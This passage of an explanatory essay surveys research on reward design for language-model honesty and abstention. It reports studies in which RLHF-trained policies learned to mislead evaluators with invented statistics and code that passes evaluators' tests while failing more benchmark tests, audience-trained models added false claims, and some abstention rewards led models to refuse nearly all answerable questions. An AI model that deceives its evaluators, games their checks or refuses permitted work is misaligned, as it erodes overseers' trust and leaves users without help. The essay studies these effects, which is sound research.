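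Suppose one labeller makes three choices in 20, 35 and 60 seconds, and the reward gaps are currently 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The method treats these as three draws:

| Comparison | Chosen from | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, gap 1.5 | all three and the zero item | 43% |
| 35 seconds, gap 1.0 | the remaining two and the zero item | 46% |
| 60 seconds, gap 0.8 | the last one and the zero item | 69% |

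The probability of the whole order is the product, 14%, and the loss is its negative logarithm. The last probability, σ(0.8), is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix timed and untimed data.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method in simulations, where they knew the true values and generated the response times themselves. It matched the accuracy of the plain loss with 61% to 83% of the data, and it estimated the sizes of the gaps better. Most of the advantage disappeared when they put all the labellers in one group, even though the times still contained information.

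Ranking by real response times gave much worse results. The researchers tested it on MultiPref, the dataset with four annotators per pair that Zhang and colleagues had studied, and repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds. They suspect the times were unreliable because the annotators also had to grade their preferences, judge separate qualities and write justifications.

They then tried other signals with the same method. Ranking comparisons by the annotators' stated strength of preference, "slight" or "clear", raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points over the plain loss, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Ranking them by how many of the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points and matched the plain loss with about 30% fewer pairs.

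Some gains came from the training method rather than from information in annotator agreement. On held-out MultiPref pairs, even a random order of strength beat the plain loss trained for the same three passes over the data, which Kaufmann and colleagues attribute to reduced overfitting. The random order did not help on RewardBench 2, so the 3.0-point gain there reflects information in the agreement between annotators.

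Agreement still does not measure how serious an error is. If one of the four annotators misses a fabricated citation, the method ranks the preference against that citation below a unanimous preference against a spelling mistake.

Response time has a more specific weakness when a completion cites a paper that doesn't exist. A labeller who searches for the paper may need several minutes to choose the completion that abstains, while one who dislikes a completion's tone can choose in seconds. Treating faster choices as stronger preferences would therefore give the least weight to the labellers who checked.

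### Written reasons

A grade, whether stated or inferred, still leaves out why the labeller preferred the winner. Wang and colleagues also had their annotators explain each preference in about four sentences, then used a language model to classify the explanations by topic. By its count, 61% discussed correctness or completeness, 24% length and 16% truthfulness.

The researchers used these texts to train models that read both completions, write a comparison and then name a winner. These models scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a version trained only to name the winner and 91.5 for a model trained with the plain loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can infer why one completion is better more effectively than it can learn this from people's explanations. They add that the dataset was small, with about 6,600 tasks, and that annotators wrote in whatever form they liked.

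The experiment tested whether imitating explanations helps a model pick the winner, but not whether reasons help a reward model set the size of a penalty. To use reasons that way, a developer might give more weight to pairs whose explanation mentions a made-up fact, or train a separate score for truthfulness. Wang and colleagues did not train their single-score reward models on the explanations, so those models learned only that the abstention won and by how much.

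## What language models learn from each kind of reward

Researchers can find out what a language model learns from a reward only by training a model on it and checking the results against something other than the judgements that produced the reward.

### More convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what language models learn from human approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then picked one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote code for benchmark problems that come with tests.

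For the reading task, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy against two reward models in separate runs. One reward model was trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. The other was trained on judgements from people who evaluated similar arguments without a time limit. The researchers had too few human judgements of code to train a reward model for it, so they imitated one. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the benchmark's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

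Thirty-five hired readers and ten computing and engineering students judged the policies' answers and programs from before and after reinforcement learning, on 250 questions per task. They had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
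|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the policies were correct. In the reading task, someone guessing between the two answers would approve about half of the wrong ones. Readers approved more than that after the policy was trained.

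The earlier break-even calculations treated the share of fabrications that labellers catch as fixed, but in this experiment training lowered it. Readers caught 59% of wrong answers before training with the task-specific reward model and 35% after. They did not compare wrong answers with abstentions, so these figures cannot be used directly in the break-even calculations. Still, a developer who measures labellers on an untrained policy's mistakes may overestimate how many they will catch after training.

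Before training, the model already made up evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it defended a wrong answer about academic journals with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing. Programs written after training were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all the students' tests while failing more of the benchmark's own tests than before.

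Policies trained on true correctness did become more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, since both versions used reinforcement learning. The result also wasn't due to a few gullible evaluators, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the policy was trained. However, the models were small and the time limits were tight. The reading task also required an answer, so the policy could not have learned to abstain.

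### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on messages that a simulated audience preferred. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two messages for each source text. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who each picked one of the two, and El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the majority's choice. They didn't use a reward model, but they trained on the usual preference signal, which marks one message as the winner and the other as the loser.

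The audience saw the messages without the source text. El and Zou had GPT-4o compare the finished models' messages with the sources and flag false claims. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict audience members' written comments on the two messages.

| Messages flagged for false claims | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
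| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in a test set of 1,024. The abstract sets this beside a 7.5% gain in engagement from the same model and method. Its other two comparisons mix results from different models or methods. For example, the 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained on winners, but the 14% rise in deceptive claims comes from Llama trained on winners and comments.

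Training on winners increased false claims in most of these cases, but the size of the effect depended on the model and the task. False claims and popularity did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate, although training barely changed how often they won. Llama's social media posts, the one case where false claims fell, won more often after training.

The comments recorded the reasons that a binary preference label leaves out, but they did not solve the problem. One pitch from a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned. An audience that hadn't seen the description could comment that it liked the material but had no way to know that the model had made it up.

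El and Zou also tested one trained model on people, who preferred Llama's new sales pitches to the original ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the pitches became more appealing to people as well as to GPT-4o-mini, but the test did not measure whether the false claims were the reason.

### A zero point for harm

Labellers can instead judge different qualities separately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues (2023) asked them to rank completions once for helpfulness and once for harm, and to mark each completion as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings and the safety marks train a cost model, C, which gives higher scores to more harmful completions. If completion a is more harmful than completion b, the loss is:

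loss = −log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s(a) × C(a)) − log σ(s(b) × C(b))

Here s is +1 for a completion marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the scores of unsafe completions above zero and the scores of safe ones below it.

Suppose two completions both recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, labellers mark both unsafe, and the cost model gives them costs of 2 and 1. The total loss is 0.75. Subtracting 3 from both costs would not change a loss based only on the ranking, because the gap between them stays the same. The total loss also uses the safety marks, which add a boundary that rankings lack, with safe completions below zero and unsafe ones above it. It rises to 3.75 because both unsafe completions now have costs below zero.

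During reinforcement learning, the policy maximises its helpfulness reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. The weight on cost grows when the average is above the limit and shrinks when it is not, so the developers do not have to fix the balance between helpfulness and cost in advance. Because the limit applies to the average, many very safe completions can still make up for a few dangerous ones. A false citation also gets a low cost if labellers see nothing harmful in it.

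OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes another way to reward refusals of harmful requests. It breaks the desired behaviour into statements about a completion, such as that it contains an apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimates whether each statement is true, and the method adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the reward model's score. The reward can therefore explicitly favour a short, polite refusal over a lecture, whereas a label that records only that a refusal won doesn't specify which kind of refusal is better.

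*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores each completion for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. A completion with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. Among safe completions, one that declines the dangerous part and offers something useful gets a higher reward than a bare refusal. This trains the policy toward the kinds of reply that users in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred to a flat no. Neither method specifies how much to penalize a false citation.

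### Marking errors by type and place

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had labellers mark the location and type of each error. The policy, Google's T5-large, answered questions from supplied passages. Labellers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences with false or unverifiable facts, and answers with missing information.

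Each type of error had its own reward model. The relevance model gave +1 or −1 to every part of a sentence between commas or semicolons, the factual model did the same for every sentence, and the completeness model scored the whole answer. The total reward, leaving out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, was:

reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × facts + 0.3 × completeness

The same workers also compared pairs of answers in the usual way, and each task took about six minutes per question. The researchers then trained one policy on each kind of feedback. According to the factual reward model, 74.9% of sentences from the starting policy were free of factual errors. Training on preferences raised this to 78.1%, and training on the marked errors raised it to 81.6%. This measure is biased towards the policy trained on marked errors, which was trained partly with the same reward model,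 but human evaluators also found fewer factual errors in that policy's answers.

People's overall preferences were less clear. In 200 comparisons, they preferred the answer from the policy trained on marked errors 61 times (30.5%) and the other policy's answer 49 times (24.5%), and called the rest ties. That difference could easily be chance.

The importance of the factual reward was clearest when the researchers removed it. When they trained the policy only for relevance and completeness, 64.0% of its sentences on the development questions were error-free, down from 73.5% for the starting policy. The trained policy answered directly without drawing on the passages and made up more of what it wrote than the starting policy had.

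Even with separate scores for all three rewards, the net penalty for a fabrication depends on how the scores are weighted. By the formula above, a false sentence loses 0.5 for its facts but gains 0.3 for each relevant part. If it has two relevant parts, adding it raises the reward by 0.1, before any change in completeness. A true sentence in its place would raise the reward by 1.1, so training still favors the truth when the policy can produce it. When it can't, the weights determine whether making something up raises the reward. Wu and colleagues found that lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the share of error-free sentences from 76% to 86%, while the average answer grew from 75 to 110 tokens.

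In a second experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of showing where a problem occurs. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using the same automatic toxicity detector in two ways. Scoring whole texts reduced the average worst-case toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, and scoring after each sentence reduced it to 0.081. Scores that showed where the toxicity occurred helped the policy learn, without adding any information about what counts as toxic.

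### Putting a price on wrong answers

None of these rewards gives abstention a value of its own. When a developer can check answers, three numbers are enough, one each for a correct answer (R), an abstention (A) and a wrong answer (W). If the policy's answer is correct with probability p, answering has the higher expected reward when:

pR + (1 − p)W > A, which gives p > (A − W) / (R − W)

With rewards of 1, 0 and −c, this gives the threshold mentioned earlier, c/(1 + c), which is 90% for a penalty of 9. The same formula gives the break-even points that preference labels imply, but here the developer chooses the rewards. The table shows the thresholds for several rewards researchers have used.

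| Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer | Answering pays when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 65% |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | 91% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The first row is the standard reward for tasks with checkable answers, and it never makes abstaining worthwhile. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested whether instructions could make up for this in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

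The researchers then added the penalty to training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%. The model abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones, so it had learned a good deal about which puzzles it could solve.

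They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by one percentage point. Raising it to 10 removed more errors, but the model lost about seven correct answers for each further error it avoided. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the user, and the novelist would probably prefer the second row and the lawyer the third. The results may be slightly too favorable because the researchers used the same validation problems to choose their checkpoints.

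The researchers tried training a single model to serve both users, with the penalty stated in each prompt. It responded only weakly to the stated value and did not match the separately trained models. At least with this method, a developer would need separate models for the lawyer and the novelist.

### Policies that stop answering

Rewards for abstention can also make a model abstain too often. With a penalty of 20, which sets the threshold at 95%, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model abstained on everything. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but this gradually fell to 10% by step 300. When the researchers scored both models with a penalty of 20, the one trained with a penalty of 10 did better, so the training penalty that works best need not match how bad an error actually is.

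*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the reward for abstaining was varied. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
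|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 38% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The threshold helps explain why the models differ. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right. If it couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it would do best by answering everything when the threshold was 38% and nothing when it was 50%. Its behaviour changed at about that point, although the 15 correct and 6 wrong answers it still gave in the third row show that it could distinguish them to some extent. Qwen started at 67.5%, above the highest threshold, and kept answering most questions. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

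On open-ended mathematics, the reward did not teach Granite to abstain. The untrained model abstained on only 0.03% of problems even when the prompt allowed it, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, a difficulty Goldberg had pointed out. Jha and colleagues then added a stage before reinforcement learning in which they trained the model to imitate answers, a random 30% of which had been replaced with "I don't know". Afterwards, the model abstained on 39% of problems but answered only 35% correctly, compared with 46% for the untrained model when it was also allowed to abstain.

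Agents that search for information before answering may also learn to abstain because it is much easier than searching. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that need several Wikipedia searches. The model reached 49.3% accuracy when it received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. When it also received a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, it refused 99.9% of questions.

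The threshold for that reward is only 5%, and the agent could evidently have learned to do far better. But training depends on the policy's current ability. An agent that does not yet search well earns more reward by abstaining, and once it abstains on everything, it gets no practice at searching.

First training the agent to imitate a stronger model's searches prevented this collapse. The researchers also replaced the fixed reward with one that depends on the question. They estimated p, the chance that an agent trained without an abstention option would answer correctly, and set the reward for abstaining to:

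A = 1 − p^γ

γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ makes the agent more willing to answer. With γ at 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.02 on a question the agent used to get right 90% of the time, and 0.45 on one it got right 5% of the time. A further correction lowers the reward whenever the agent abstains more than expected across a batch.

| Reward for abstaining, after imitation training | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of questions answered | Abstained |
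|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 55.9% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 64.9% | 23.9% |
| Depends on the question | 52.9% | 66.2% | 19.2% |

The question-specific reward did better than the fixed one on both measures of accuracy. It also worked without imitation training, with the agent answering 45.9% of questions correctly and abstaining on 24.6%. But the developers chose γ for a good balance between answering and abstaining, and the formula doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong answer for the person who asked.

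### Free abstention and needless refusals

Some questions are impossible for any model to answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. One of the unanswerable questions is to find x² + y when y is not given. A model that abstains should say that y is missing, just as a reply to the tenant should mention the missing lease.

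The reward depends on whether the question can be answered. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and correctly explaining what is missing earns another 0.7. A separate model compares the explanation with a reference. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1.

The researchers tested what happened without that last penalty.

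| | Answerable: correct | Answerable: needlessly abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: explained what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

When abstaining carried no penalty, the model needlessly abstained on more than a third of the questions it could have tried to answer. To see why, suppose the model can explain correctly what is missing from an unanswerable question, and has a 50% chance of answering correctly if an answer exists. Without the penalty, it should try to answer only if it is at least 67% sure that the question is answerable, but with the penalty this threshold drops to 40%.

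Unusually, the full reward records the reason for abstaining as well as the decision to abstain. When the researchers removed the part for explanations, the share of unanswerable questions with a correct explanation fell from 55.1% to 50.2%. The drop was small, probably because the model had already learned to explain itself through imitation training.

This reward would not solve the problem of the obscure researcher's first paper. That question has an answer, so it would be labelled answerable in the training data even if the policy didn't know the title. "I don't know" would receive −1 and a false citation would receive 0. Liang and colleagues' reward teaches a policy to recognise gaps in a question, but the lawyer also needs it to recognise when it doesn't know the answer.

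### A two-valued reward that teaches abstention

A reward with only two values can also teach a model to abstain, although all these methods give abstention a different value from correct and wrong answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 if nothing in a completion contradicted documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. An abstention contradicts nothing, so it receives the same reward as a correct answer.

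The model was tested on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and was told to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after training | 18% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after training | 44% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

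Nearly all the new abstentions replaced wrong answers. On PopQA, the share of wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points and the share of correct answers fell by about 2. When the researchers required an answer to every question, the model was as accurate as it was before training, so the training had not reduced its ability to answer correctly.

This seems to conflict with the threshold formula, which gives 100% for these rewards. If reward were the only objective, abstaining would always do at least as well as answering. The policy still answers because training also penalizes it for drifting from the starting model. With that penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each completion by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one. Correct answers and abstentions have the same reward, so their probabilities keep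 their original ratio, while wrong answers become less likely.

Suppose the starting model answers one question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 35% of the time and abstains the other 5%. If training removed every wrong answer, it would answer correctly 92% of the time and abstain 8%. On a harder question, it might start at 2% correct, 88% wrong and 10% abstaining. After the same training, it would abstain 83% of the time. The same reward therefore leads the model to answer the first question most of the time and abstain on the second most of the time, without anyone choosing a threshold. This requires a starting model that already abstains sometimes, and Granite did not abstain on mathematics.

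The reward also improved longer texts. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. When the drift penalty was too weak, however, the model wrote very short, uninformative replies, because they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Chen and colleagues compared Binary RAR with two rewards that have many more values. The first was a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. Training with it increased the share of false claims in long texts from 61.9% to 65.4%, whereas Binary RAR reduced it to 37.5%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality rating by only 0.1. The second reward, VeriScore, measured the share of claims that the evidence supported. It reduced false claims to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2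 as it learned to make safer, more superficial statements. The score with Binary RAR was 53.9.

A binary preference label and Binary RAR both have two values, but the preference label records which completion someone chose, while Binary RAR records whether a check against evidence found an error. The number of values matters less than what they measure and which value an abstention receives.

### Requests with no answer key

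Most of these rewards need something to check the answer against. Reinforced Hesitation needs a known solution, the search agents need a reference answer, and Abstain-R1 needs a record of which questions are unanswerable and why. A request for advice on whether to leave a job has none of these. A developer can still choose a penalty for bad advice, but the training program has no way to determine when to apply it.

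Binary RAR applies more widely because it was trained on ordinary requests and can check a long text that has no single correct answer. It still depends on what a search finds. The training data included only requests whose replies contained checkable facts and that had at least three relevant web pages, which may exclude many obscure subjects. The check also looks only for contradictions, so if no retrieved page contradicts an invented title for the researcher's first paper, the false citation gets a reward of 1, the same as an abstention.

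Open-ended requests also allow replies that are neither full answers nor abstentions. A model might explain the usual notice period for a tenancy, say which part depends on the missing lease and ask for the relevant page. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* separates these partial answers from abstentions and safety refusals, and limits its scoring proposal to questions with discrete answers. To score a partial answer, a developer would have to judge how useful the general information was, whether the model left out the right details and how much harm a mistake in the rest could do. People can make those judgements, but three fixed rewards for correct, wrong and "I don't know" cannot record them.
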